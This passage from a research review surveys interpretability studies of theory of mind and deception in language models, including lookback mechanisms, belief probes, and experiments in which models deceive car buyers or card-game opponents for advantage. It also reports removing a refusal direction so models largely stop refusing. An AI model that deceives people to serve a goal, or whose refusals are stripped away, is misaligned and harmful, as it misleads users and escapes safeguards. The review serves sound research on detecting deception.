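This difference also weakens the forward inference. Researchers can fairly safely assume that people reading about Barbara's shoes think about what Barbara believes. If a model can answer the same question from surface patterns in the text, the contrast between belief and photograph stories doesn't isolate belief reasoning.

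Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, argue that researchers disagree about theory of mind in models partly because some take it to mean giving the same answers as people, while others take it to mean reaching those answers by the same kind of computation. For example, a program could match a person's answers to multiplication problems by looking them up in a table, without doing any multiplication. An engineer could raise its score by adding missing answers to the table without changing its method.

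Most evidence for theory of mind in models is that their answers match people's. For example, GPT-4 scored 100% on localizer stories that researchers had used to find theory-of-mind regions in people. This shows that a strong model can answer such questions, but not how it does so.

Hu, Sosa and Ullman give an example of how a model could be right for the wrong reason. Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen, and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is out. A model could correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen simply because forks are usually in kitchens. Units that helped it produce this answer might represent where household objects belong, and removing them could lower its score on a belief test.

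Models can also fail a theory-of-mind test for reasons unrelated to reasoning about minds. In the standard story about popcorn in a bag labelled "chocolate", Sam should believe the label because she can't see inside. When the bag was made transparent, models that had passed the original test still predicted that Sam would expect chocolate. They may have learned to associate a misleading label with a false belief, or they may have followed Sam's perspective correctly but failed to work out that she could see the popcorn through a transparent bag. People also do worse on altered versions, though not as badly as the models did.

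Hu, Sosa and Ullman recommend identifying such extra demands and testing for them separately. They also recommend comparing models with measured human scores instead of assuming that people always succeed.

They favour the definition based on computation, but warn that looking inside a model, as localizers do, doesn't settle what should count as theory of mind. A researcher first has to propose a computation. One candidate from cognitive science is inverse planning, in which an observer works backwards from someone's action to the beliefs and desires that would make it sensible. It predicts that a model should represent beliefs, desires and goals as separate variables. A contrast between beliefs and photographs wasn't designed to test that prediction.

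### How the dispute stands

Recent tests give reason to doubt that the kinds of models used in localizer studies reason about minds. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open-weight models, including relatives of the Llama and Qwen models in the localizer studies. They used 192 short passages in which one character moves another's object while the owner is either present or absent. The passages mentioned both locations equally often and in varied order, so always choosing the last one mentioned would score only 50%.

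14 of the models (34%) responded reliably to whether the owner had seen the move. Average accuracy was 56.4% and the best model reached 74.5%, compared with about 82.7% for people. Larger models generally did better. If a model's answers barely differ between the two situations, there may be little belief reasoning for a localizer to find.

Trott and colleagues also found that both people and models were more likely to choose the object's original location after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the", whatever John had seen. This effect was about as large in people as in a typical model, whereas the effect of what John had seen was much larger in people. The team suggests that "thinks" is a cue that the thought may be false, and that models can learn this from how people use the word. A unit that responds to "thinks" could therefore help a model answer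 false-belief questions without representing what anyone knows. This cue can't explain the ablation results on ToMi questions such as "Where will Anne look for celery?", because those questions don't contain the word "thinks".

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, do much better. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) found that several models from 2025 were close to perfect on classic tests and handled most altered versions. But nearly all of them failed two kinds of altered story. In one, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is out. Adu would presumably see the flower when he came back, but Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" and answered that he would look on the chest.

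de Haan and colleagues think that reasoning training makes models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach, rather than giving them a new form of theory of mind. With only a few altered stories and no look inside the models, their study can't rule out the alternative. It does raise a practical problem for localizers, which record activity while a model reads the stimuli. A reasoning model may do much of its work on beliefs later, while it writes out its steps.

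Researchers now argue more about what passing the standard tests shows than about whether models can pass them. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) concludes that models have reached important developmental milestones on structured tests, but that the depth and generality of the ability remain uncertain. It reports the criticism that most tests measure "literal" theory of mind (predicting behaviour from stated beliefs) and neglect "functional" theory of mind (adapting to a partner). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the dispute as one about construct validity, or whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure.

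Better stimuli can at least rule out known shortcuts. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) uses stories in which a model can't succeed by choosing the most recent location, copying from the text or following a familiar template. A localizer study could do something similar with Sam's bag of popcorn. The opaque and transparent bags have the same misleading label, but Sam has a false belief only when the bag is opaque. If the model correctly answers that Sam expects popcorn in the transparent bag, but a supposed false-belief unit is just as active as it was with the opaque bag, the unit is responding to something else, such as the label.

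## How do models track beliefs when the mechanism is traced directly?

Even a flawless localizer would not show how a model gets from a story to the answer "Anne will look in the basket". Researchers who trace mechanisms start from the answer. They identify the fact that determines it, such as whether Anne saw the move, and look for the token and layer where an activation represents that fact. Their main tool is activation patching, which supports a proposed mechanism if it changes the answer in the way the mechanism predicts.

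Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) give the most complete account so far in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. They studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers.

### Two people, two containers, two drinks

In one of the stories, Bob and Carla are working in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. The instructions state that a character forms a belief only by doing something or seeing it done, and that the answer is "unknown" if the character has no belief. So Carla believes the cup contains coffee, but Bob has no belief about the cup, and the correct answer for him is "unknown".

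The team proposes that the model answers the question about Carla and her cup as follows:

1. The vectors at the names and containers come to include tags for order of appearance. Bob is the first character and Carla the second, and the bottle is the first object and the cup the second (layers 20–34). The drinks get tags too.
2. Copies of the tags for Carla and the cup move to the token "coffee", beside its own tag as the second drink (layers 33–38). This binds the person, the container and the drink together.
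3. When the question names Carla and the cup, other copies of their tags move to the last token of the prompt, the colon after "Answer" (by layer 34).
4. Attention at the colon compares those copies with the ones stored at each drink. They match at "coffee", so the colon receives the tag "second drink", which it holds in layers 34–52.
5. A second search uses this tag to find the second drink and fetches the word "coffee" (layers 52–56).

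The team calls each search a lookback. The model keeps one copy of a tag with the stored information and carries another forward, so that a later token can find the information by matching the two. This works like a pointer in programming, which records where a value is stored instead of the value itself. The design makes sense for a model that reads the story before the question, because it can label everything and then retrieve only what it needs to answer.

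To test the last two steps, the team wrote a second story in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, and Bob then fills the bottle with water. They copied the vector at the final colon from this story into the original, one layer at a time. From layer 56 on, the answer changed from coffee to tea in all 80 pairs of stories, so by that layer the vector contains the answer itself.

Between layers 34 and 52, the same operation consistently changed the answer to beer, which is the wrong answer to this question in both stories. Carla's drink comes first in the second story, and beer comes first in the original, so the copied vector must have carried something like "first drink". This result is much better evidence than a drop in accuracy after ablation, because general damage to the model would be very unlikely to produce the one wrong word that the theory predicts.

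To test the binding step, the team reversed the order of the two sentences but kept the drinks the same. They then replaced the vector at each drink with the vector for the same drink in the reversed story. This changed only the tags, but the answer flipped from coffee to beer, most reliably in layers 33–38. Replacing the vectors at the names and containers also flipped the answer, but only if the team held the vectors at the drinks fixed. Otherwise both copies of each tag changed together and still matched, so the answer stayed the same, as the theory predicts.

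The information occupies a small part of each vector. The team replaced only that part, using

h_new = P h_other + (I − P) h_original,

where P keeps a few chosen directions and discards the rest. In an earlier preprint, Prakash and colleagues needed just 9 directions for the tag at the colon and 14 for the binding at the drinks, in vectors of 8,192 numbers. Each direction is a weighted mixture of coordinates, the kind of pattern that a localizer can miss.

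### Who saw whom

If the story also says "Bob can observe Carla's actions. Carla cannot observe Bob's actions," then Bob should now believe that the cup contains coffee. The proposed explanation is a third lookback, in which the model creates a separate tag for the sentence about who can see whom. One copy of the tag stays at that sentence and another moves to the question.

The team tested this by patching from a story in which the character could see into one in which the character could not, and checking whether the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the name of the drink. Patching the sentences about visibility worked in layers 10–23, and patching the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. In layers 24–31, neither worked alone, but patching both together worked from layer 10 onwards. That fits a lookback in layers 24–31, since replacing only one copy of a tag would break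 the match.

It is less certain what this lookback fetches. The team thinks it fetches the order tag of the person being watched, which would lead from Bob's question to the drink bound to Carla. They base this on experiments that block attention between sentences, and acknowledge that stories with only two characters can't show whether it is right.

Prakash and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. They chose these models because each scored above 80% both with and without the sentences about visibility, and they patched only stories that the model answered correctly. Many smaller models can't do the task. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for instance, scored 72% without those sentences and 31% with them. Models of this size supplied most of the evidence in the localizer studies, and some of them may have no working visibility lookback to find. (The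 unusual answer "unknown" may also have cost them points.)

The main experiments don't test false beliefs, because Bob and Carla are either informed or ignorant and never mistaken. The team therefore ran some of the tests on BigToM, a benchmark with true-belief and false-belief versions of each story. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces it with almond milk while Noor either watches or doesn't see. On these stories, Llama-3-70B-Instruct held the order tag at the last token in layers 33–51 and the answer after layer 59, much as in the main experiments. The team calls this result preliminary because BigToM's stories don't allow all the same swaps.

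The directions that carried the tags differed considerably between the two sets of stories, even though the steps looked the same. So a researcher could find the right directions for Bob and Carla and still miss the ones for Noor.

### Reading beliefs from attention heads

Earlier work looked for representations of beliefs. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, gave Mistral-7B a BigToM story followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk". They trained two probes on each attention head at the last token. One predicted whether the statement was true according to Noor, a character in the story, and the other whether it was true according to an all-knowing narrator.

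Probes could read the narrator's view from many attention heads. For Noor's view, probes on most heads did no better than guessing, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. The 2025 study *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* extended this kind of probing to models that process video, and also found information about beliefs in heads from the middle layers onwards.

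To test whether the model uses this information, Zhu and colleagues steered the most informative heads by adding a chosen direction to their activations while the model answered. The joint direction in the table points towards "true for the character, false in reality". The last column gives the percentage of scenarios in which the model answered both versions correctly.

| Model and direction added | True belief | False belief | Both |
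|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, none | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral-7B, random | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Mistral-7B, towards the character's belief | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| Mistral-7B, away from the narrator's belief | 84 | 49 | 41 |
| Mistral-7B, joint | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B, none | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-7B, random | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-7B, joint | 63 | 74 | 38 |

The result is impressive for Mistral-7B, where the last column nearly doubles, but not for DeepSeek-7B. DeepSeek-7B's false-belief accuracy rose by 27 points, but its true-belief accuracy fell by 10, and it got both versions right no more often than with a random direction. Steering seems mainly to have pushed it towards answers that differ from reality.

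The directions carried over to related tasks to some extent. Applying the directions found with belief questions to questions about what a character would do next raised the share of scenarios in which Mistral-7B got both answers right from 26% to 33%.

### How fragile are these representations?

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues extended the probing to models of different sizes and kinds of training in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (2025). Larger and fine-tuned models represented other people's beliefs better, and control tasks suggested that the probes weren't just picking up spurious correlations. But the representations were sensitive to prompt wording, and the 2024 workshop version, *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models*, reports that this included changes that should have helped. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, only the representations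 of the characters' beliefs were fragile, while those of the narrator's view stayed fairly stable.

This could mean that models track beliefs unreliably, or that a probe trained on one prompt reads the wrong direction on another, as the different directions for Carla and Noor would suggest. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could train a new probe for each prompt and compare its accuracy with that of the model's own answers. If both fell together, the model would be losing track of the belief.

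Bortoletto and colleagues also corrected some wrong answers by editing activations, and they could do this without training a probe.

### Predicting minds and claiming to have one

In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's ability to predict other minds is linked to its attributing a mind to itself. Developers often train chatbots not to claim consciousness, and the team wanted to know whether this training also makes the chatbots worse at understanding other minds.

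They used two Gemma models and Llama-3-8B, all fine-tuned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. First they averaged each model's activations over harmful requests and over harmless ones and subtracted one average from the other. This is a contrast too, but it gives a single direction r across all coordinates instead of a list of units. They then removed that direction from every activation x while the model ran:

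x_new = x − r (r · x), with r scaled to length 1.

This largely stops a model from refusing. It also raised the models' ratings of their own agency by 2.9 points, their consciousness by 2.1 and their sentience by 1.8, on a scale from 0 to 10. Scores on three theory-of-mind benchmarks changed by +2.4, −4.2 and +0.8 points, but none of these changes was significant.

The team also compared directions inside Llama-3-8B before and after fine-tuning. The cosine similarity between the safety direction and the direction for attributing minds to non-human things fell by an average of 0.167. The theory-of-mind direction's similarity to the safety direction changed by an average of 0.001.

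*Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) also reports that removing the safety direction raised the models' ratings of their own minds, from 2.2 to 4.8, without significantly impairing theory of mind. Adding a direction for claiming consciousness raised the ratings to 7.0.

So a model's statements about its own mind are a poor guide to how well it predicts what other people think, and a localizer built from stories about other people may not find whatever controls those statements. But the studies show this separation in only one direction, because none of them damaged theory of mind and checked whether self-attribution survived. The drop of 4.2 points was close to significance (p = 0.063), so a modest real decline remains possible. Since the intervention targeted refusal, it may only have removed a trained tendency to deny having a mind.

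### Is the lookup special to minds?

The first five steps for Carla's coffee don't require the story to involve a mind. A model could use the same tags and searches to work out what is in Box 1, and other researchers had already found ordering tags in sentences that only describe objects. This would explain why removing the units that Tsvilodub and colleagues selected also hurt entity tracking. Consistent with this, *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) finds that once a model has a reliable record of what happened in a story, it has much less difficulty with beliefs than its overall scores suggest.

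Steele, Wen and Han (2026) came close to testing the belief and photograph contrast itself in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*. Their texts give an object one colour in reality and another in a painting, a belief, the past or a hypothetical situation, as in "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." They trained a small set of directions to control which of the two colours the model gives for one kind of text, then applied it unchanged to the others. They scored the transfer as

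(changed answers on the other kinds − changed answers with random directions) / (changed answers on the original kind − changed answers with random directions).

A score of 0 means no better than random directions and 1 means complete transfer. The three models scored 0.73, 0.89 and 0.71, all above the 0.7 threshold the team had set in advance, and belief was not distinct from the rest.

If the model uses the same mechanism to track Barbara's outdated belief and the museum's outdated map, the subtraction removes that mechanism along with the other demands the two tasks share. This shared processing may be most of what the model does, and the remaining units could reflect little more than differences in wording.

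A localizer would have trouble detecting the lookback even if photograph stories didn't use it. Suppose the right answer is the first place mentioned in half the belief stories and the second in the other half. The tag at the last token then means "first" in half the stories and "second" in the rest, so its average carries no information about belief. If the photograph stories are balanced in the same way, the contrast gives a t-statistic near zero for the activation that determines every answer.

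### The case for something more

Steele and colleagues' result has limits. Directions trained on paintings, the category closest to photographs, transferred less well than the others. The main models had only about 3 billion parameters, and the texts state each belief outright. In a companion paper, *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, the same team found that three models of this size couldn't reliably infer a belief from what a character had seen, while three models with 7 billion parameters could.

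The companion paper also reports that, in the larger models, the part of the activation that stores a colour works equally well for beliefs and for reality. At the question, however, one set of directions selects the believed colour and a nearly unrelated set selects the real one. Removing the first set from OLMo-2-7B lowered accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Contrasting belief questions with reality questions after the same story could pick up this difference, which the belief and photograph stories were not built to detect.

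Stories about drinks and colours also differ greatly from most social reasoning. The instructions for Bob and Carla specify when a character has a belief, and the text states who can see whom. When there were three characters, none of the three models that Prakash and colleagues studied could consistently use that information. The lookback account also doesn't explain how a model infers someone's desires from their actions, or how it recognizes embarrassment or sarcasm. The neurons that Han and colleagues linked to social tasks may support abilities like these.

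Chulo and Joshi (2026), in *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, argue that emotional processing matters even for tracking beliefs. When they steered Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 BigToM scenarios, its accuracy rose from 32.5% to 46.7%. Probes for perceiving and valuing emotions became more active, while those for questioning and analysis became less active. But they didn't intervene on the emotional activity, so it may have accompanied the improvement without causing it. BigToM questions usually offer two options, so even the higher score would be below the 50% expected from guessing.

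The visibility lookback is the best candidate for a step specific to reasoning about minds, since it works out what a person knows from what they could see. Researchers could test this by comparing a story in which Bob can observe Carla's actions with one in which a kitchen camera records them, then asking what Bob believes and what the recording shows. If patching the sentence about the camera into a story where Bob sees nothing made the model answer as if he knew about Carla's coffee, even this step would be general. If only sentences about people had this effect, the step would be a better target for a localizer than any difference between beliefs and photographs.

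## What should a deception localizer compare?

A deception localizer would look for units that respond more when a model deceives someone than when it doesn't. A researcher building one first has to decide what counts as deceiving.

Suppose a language model is instructed to sell as many used cars as possible. It has an inspection report that lists one car's brakes as worn. A buyer asks about the brakes, and the model answers, "The brakes are in good condition." If the model represents the brakes as worn and says otherwise to make the sale, this is strategic deception. Strategic deception means producing a false belief in someone, contrary to what the model represents as true, to serve a goal.

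The same sentence can appear for other reasons:

- The report wrongly lists the brakes as good, so the model makes an honest mistake.
- The buyer is testing the model and has told it to answer every question falsely.
- The model is writing a scene for a novel about a crooked car dealer.
- The model is reading a transcript and has to say whether the dealer was lying.

Each of these cases shares a feature with strategic deception but is not an example of it. The mistake produces a false statement, the test requires withholding a known answer, the novel requires inventing a lie, and the transcript involves the idea of lying. If the controls leave out one of these cases, the localizer may select units that respond to the feature that case shares with deception.

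If a car dealership orders a model to say that a car's faulty brakes are fine, and a buyer believes it, the model has deceived the buyer. But a unit active at the time may have been responding only to the order.

### "Answer honestly" against "answer falsely"

In the simplest contrast, a model answers the same questions under two instructions. If asked for the capital of France, it should say "Paris" when told to answer honestly and perhaps "Rome" when told to answer falsely.

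At least four differences could produce a high *t*:

1. The prompts contain different words, so a unit that responds to "falsely" would pass.
2. One answer is true and the other is false. True answers are usually more predictable too, so a unit that responds to unlikely words would pass.
3. The model has to hold back an answer it knows, which could activate units that suppress any obvious response.
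4. The model may intend to mislead someone.

The localizer is meant to find only the last of these, which may be missing. The person who asked for a false answer knows that "Rome" is wrong, so nobody ends up with a false belief.

### What happened when people lied in scanners

Brain researchers have run much the same contrast on people. They look for regions that are more active during lies than during true answers, and take these to be the neural correlates of deception (Farah, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2014, *Functional MRI-based lie detection*).

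Meier, Ray and colleagues (2021) combined 45 fMRI studies in *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions* and found seven areas that responded more to deceptive than to honest behaviour. These were the left and right insula (a fold deep in the side of the brain), the left and right supramarginal gyrus (next to the temporo-parietal junction), and three areas in the frontal lobes.

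The team then used a large database of brain-imaging results to find what else activates these areas. Four of the seven were significantly linked to attention. The frontal area near the midline was most strongly linked to button-pressing tasks, and the right insula to tasks about pain. An earlier meta-analysis by Christ and colleagues had linked 10 of 13 deception-related regions to working memory, holding back a response or switching between tasks. People need these abilities for many demanding tasks, so the activity could reflect effort and control as much as lying. *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector* rejects inferring a lie from such activity, for the reasons Poldrack gave against reverse inference.

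The 45 pooled studies also measured different things. By Meier and colleagues' classification, researchers told people to lie in 26 studies and let them choose whether to lie in 10. One study did both, and eight did neither. In some of those eight, people judged lies told by others, and one appears to have used a logic task about showing that a rule is false.

Comparing lies with honest mistakes gives mixed results. *Novel Approaches and Cognitive Neuroscience Perspectives on False Memory and Deception* reports that false memories and instructed lies both produced more prefrontal activity than true memories, with no difference between the two. It suggests that lying about a word list, with little at stake, may not require the same processing as deceiving someone face to face. In a 2009 experiment by Tatia Lee and colleagues, people feigned memory loss. Their faked answers produced eight peaks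 of extra brain activity compared with correct answers, but only three compared with honest errors. Using honest errors as the comparison removed some of the difference, though counting peaks is a crude way to measure it.

### Selfishness and other people's beliefs

Lies usually benefit the liar, so a contrast between lying and telling the truth may pick up self-interest. Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, tested this with two games. In both, a second player chose between two options, but only the participant saw what each option paid. One option might pay the participant $10 and the second player $7, and the other would reverse the amounts. In the deception game, the participant told the second player which option would earn that player more money. In the control game, the participant only said which option they preferred. Naming the option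 that paid the participant more was therefore a lie in the deception game but not in the control game.

A classifier trained on brain activity from the deception game distinguished a person's average activity during lies from their average activity during true messages 78.8% of the time. When applied to the control game, it separated selfish from generous recommendations 69.7% of the time, which was not significantly worse. It did no better than chance at separating lies from openly selfish choices.

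The brain may still have a signal specific to deception. Lee and colleagues retrained the classifier to predict lies while performing at chance on the control game, and it could then distinguish lies from openly selfish choices. Some frontal regions still carried useful information after this correction, but the primary visual cortex did not.

Deceiving someone also requires keeping track of what they believe. Volz and colleagues (2015), in *The neural basis of deception in strategic interactions*, studied a game in which people could mislead an opponent by sending a true message that they expected the opponent not to follow. Zheltyakova, Kireev and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of deception in a social context*, repeated the experiment with 23 people. Both lies and misleading truths produced more activity than plain truth in the temporo-parietal junction and the left precuneus,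 at locations within the group map for the belief and photograph stories.

So the response can't depend only on saying something false. But it doesn't isolate deception, because the theory-of-mind localizer finds the same areas using a task that involves no deception. Effort could also explain the response, since people took about 2.6 seconds to send a plain truth, 2.8 to lie and 3.1 to mislead with a true message.

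### A better contrast

The target condition should give a language model a reason to deceive without mentioning lies. The researcher can run the car-selling prompt many times and keep both the honest and the deceptive answers. To check that the model picks up the information about the brakes, the researcher can ask it in a separate conversation to summarize the report.

Using one prompt for both kinds of answer removes any difference in instructions. But until the two answers differ by at least one token, the model has processed identical text, so its activations are identical. The usual measurement, at the last token before the answer, would therefore show no difference. The researcher has to record later, while the model reasons or answers. By then the texts differ, which can itself change the activations, so controls that contain the same false sentence are especially useful.

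| Comparison | What the model does | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | Says that the brakes are worn | Responses to the car, the buyer and the instructions |
| Wrong by ignorance | Repeats a faulty report that lists the brakes as good | Responses to the false sentence itself |
| Told to be wrong | Says that the brakes are good because the buyer asked for a false answer | Holding back a known answer |
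| Acting a liar | Writes the same line for a crooked dealer in a novel | Inventing a lie for somebody to tell |
| Openly selfish | Says "I'd prefer you to buy this car" | Pursuing the sale |
| Correcting a mistake | Tells a buyer who thinks the brakes are new that they are worn | Keeping track of a false belief |
| Misleading with a true statement | Says "A mechanic checked the brakes last week" and leaves out the result | Units that respond only when a statement is false |

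The misleading true statement should be a second target, not a control. The model is still deceiving the buyer, so subtracting this condition would also remove activity related to the intention to mislead. A good candidate unit would respond more to each form of deceit than to any of the six controls.

The minimum statistic can enforce this if the researcher requires it to be positive. The stories also need balancing, because every lie about worn brakes makes the car sound better than it is. In half of them, the model could instead be buying cars for the dealership and tell an owner that good brakes are worn.

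A unit could pass all these comparisons and still respond to something else, such as the risk of getting caught. Ablation would test the units further. Removing the selected units should make the model deceive buyers less often but leave it able to read the report, write the scene for the novel and give a false answer on request.

### Recognizing a lie is a different task

Bosco, Parola and colleagues (2017), in *Neural correlates underlying the comprehension of deceitful and ironic communicative intentions*, studied how people understand lies told by others. They wrote 12 remarks and put each at the end of four stories. For example, "It's a beautiful day!" is sincere if the sun is shining. It is deceitful if Mark knows rain is coming but wants Ann to go to the seaside with him. It is ironic if it follows a clap of thunder at a picnic, and meaningless as a reply to a question about a tin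 of paint. Since the remark stays the same, its wording can't explain a difference between conditions.

Deceitful remarks produced more activity than sincere ones in left frontal areas and the right cerebellum. Ironic remarks also activated the left temporo-parietal junction. However, the direct comparison of irony and deceit found a difference only in the left middle temporal gyrus, so these results don't show that understanding irony requires more theory of mind than understanding deceit. The analysis included only 18 people and could easily have missed a response to deceit in the temporo-parietal junction. Participants also labelled sincere remarks more accurately (97%) than deceitful ones (92%), so the extra activity for deceit may again reflect effort.

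Tsvilodub and colleagues based their communicative-intent suite on these stories. In one deceitful item, Oliver finds his manager's poems boring but wants to make a good impression, so he says, "It was deeply moving, I loved every minute." The model has to classify this remark as one of the four kinds.

When the model correctly answers "deceitful", it is telling the truth about somebody else's lie. It has no reason to mislead anyone in any of the four conditions, so the selected units can't be read as units for deceiving. They may help the model recognize deceit, or merely help it produce the right label. (Removing them did no more damage to theory-of-mind scores than removing control units.)

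The suite has two other weaknesses as a deception localizer. It groups deceitful and ironic remarks as targets, so a unit that responds only to irony can pass the simple contrast. The minimum statistic would favour units that respond to what deceit and irony have in common, such as a gap between a speaker's words and thoughts. The new stories also lack the best feature of the originals, which kept the remark the same across conditions. In the new stories, Oliver's lie is lavish praise, while the example of a literal remark is "I'll make another one", said about burnt toast.

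A model might use the same units to recognize lies and to tell them. To find out, a researcher could select units separately for each ability, then test whether removing either set affects both abilities.

### The closest experiment so far

*The Point of No Return* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2026) appears to come closest to a full localizer study of a model's own deception. Merrill and Srivastava placed four reasoning models in five situations where deception was advantageous, including a card game, a used-car sale and a negotiation over a job offer, but never told them to deceive. Because the true state of each situation was known, a rule could label each response as honest or deceptive.

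Researchers ran models many times from each starting point to get both honest and deceptive responses. They then looked for turning points, which they defined as sentences in the model's written reasoning that raised the rate of deception by more than 30 percentage points. To measure the rate at a given sentence, they kept the text up to that sentence, generated 50 continuations and counted the deceptive ones. Depending on the model, 16% to 58% of deceptive responses had a turning point, which came on average 57% to 67% of the way through the reasoning. A localizer that recorded activations only at the last token of the prompt would miss these turning points.

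At each turning point, Merrill and Srivastava compared the deceptive sentence with an honest one the model had generated from the same preceding text. They selected the 0.8% to 8.3% of attention heads whose activations seemed to matter most in the card game. Replacing these activations with those from the honest sentence made the deceptive sentence 31% to 77% less likely in the other four situations. The effect was usually below 15% for random heads, including those from the same layers.

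Like a localizer study, this experiment has a contrast, a selected set of components and matched controls. But it patches attention heads instead of ablating units, and it mainly measures the probability of one sentence, not whether the model goes on to deceive. In a smaller test on one model, adding an "honest" direction at the selected heads lowered the deception rate from 63% to 52%.

It also lacks most of the controls in the table. Replacing activations might make a sentence less likely whenever two sentences lead to different decisions, even if both are honest. Running the same test on pairs of honest sentences, such as sincere recommendations of two different cars, would show how much of the effect is specific to deception. Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge that they label deception by comparing what a model does with the true state of the situation, without measuring intent. In one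 situation, the model earns money for each instruction it gives to someone in a maze, and any move off the shortest path counts as deceptive. A model that misread the maze would get the same label as one that deliberately gave extra instructions to earn more.

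## What have deception contrasts found in language models?

Most of the studies train a linear probe instead of ranking units. The probe finds a direction that can involve all the coordinates. Researchers usually score it by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. An AUC well below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank honest answers above lies.

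A high AUC is weak evidence by itself, because a probe can reach one when no model has deceived anybody.

### Wrong answers and lies to order

Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned two copies of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, one on correct answers to a set of questions and the other on plausible wrong answers. Training on wrong answers gives a model no reason to deceive and doesn't require it to know the right answer. Even so, probes distinguished the two copies with an AUC of at least 0.9997 in every model.

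Zolfaghari then trained two more copies on random data unrelated to honesty, and probes distinguished those almost as well (0.99 to 1.00). Fine-tuning apparently changes a model in ways that probes can detect, whatever the training data. The direction separating these two copies barely overlapped with the direction for wrong answers, but that is weak reassurance because a different pair of training runs could produce a different direction. When Zolfaghari reworded the questions, the AUC for wrong answers fell to between 0.52 and 0.59.

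Telling a model to lie gives a slightly better contrast, because the model may then know the answer it is withholding. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to judge statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" as true or false. The prompt described the model as an honest assistant, a dishonest one that must answer incorrectly, or simply an assistant.

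They used sparse autoencoders to break the activations into features. In the Llama model, the average features were nearly the same under the honest and neutral prompts (a cosine similarity above 0.95), while the dishonest prompt changed them sharply, most of all around layer 16. In the paper's reported results, the features that changed most are active under one instruction and nearly inactive under the other, though the paper describes them as flipping sign.

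These features could be responding to the word "dishonest" in the prompt, and Long and colleagues state that they ran no causal test. Their data would allow a better comparison, between statements the model lied about and statements it judged correctly under the same instruction to deceive. On negated statements, such as one saying that the Spanish word "dos" does not mean "enemy", the Llama model normally judged 94% correctly. When told to deceive, it still judged 32% correctly, so it must have failed to lie about at least a quarter of the negated statements. A feature that marks lying should be less active on those than on the ones the model did lie about.

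Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, had six models write arguments for right and wrong answers to exam questions. All six came from the Qwen 2.5 family or were reasoning models distilled from it. Probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 70% to 80% accuracy on larger ones, and exceeded 90% only on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Small models may not encode which answer is right, which would leave nothing for a probe to detect. The models also argued for wrong answers on request, much like a student assigned one side of a debate, and Boxo and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be true deception.

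### How many directions are there?

Boxo and colleagues also counted directions, using iterative nullspace projection. They trained a probe, removed its direction from every activation, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. This took about 20 rounds in a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in two larger models.

This counts against the idea of a small set of deception units, though the number of directions matters less than how widely each one is spread across coordinates. Suppose deception shifts a vector of 5,000 coordinates along one direction that weights them all equally. Removing that direction erases the whole difference, but zeroing the 50 coordinates that a localizer would keep as its top 1% erases only 1% of it. Zeroing the selected coordinates can therefore leave most of the information intact even when it lies along a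 single direction, and with 100 directions it could survive in many more places.

The count doesn't mean that the model has 100 mechanisms for deceiving, because arguments for wrong answers may also differ from honest ones in confidence, vocabulary and structure, and a probe can use any of these. The number of rounds also partly reflects how slowly the method removes the difference between the two groups. A linear probe can't distinguish the groups once their average activations are equal, and making the averages equal requires a change along only one direction.

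In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) refined the method to find out how general the directions are. They used five kinds of true and false statements (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) and several kinds of lie. They first removed directions that worked for all of these, then directions shared by some, and finally looked for directions in each kind separately.

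They extracted five general directions. The first classified between 85% and 100% of examples correctly in every category. The last directions they extracted worked well for one category and were close to chance on the others. So the model has both general and specialized directions, and a contrast built from one kind of lie may yield a mixture of the two.

### Lying compared with not knowing better

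A lie and an honest mistake can consist of the same words. To separate them, *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) trained GPT-2 small and medium, two old models with 117 and 345 million parameters, to answer questions correctly unless a trigger word came first, in which case they gave a wrong answer. A second copy, the "naive liar", learned only the wrong answers. After the trigger word, both copies give the same false answer, but only the first has also learned the correct one.

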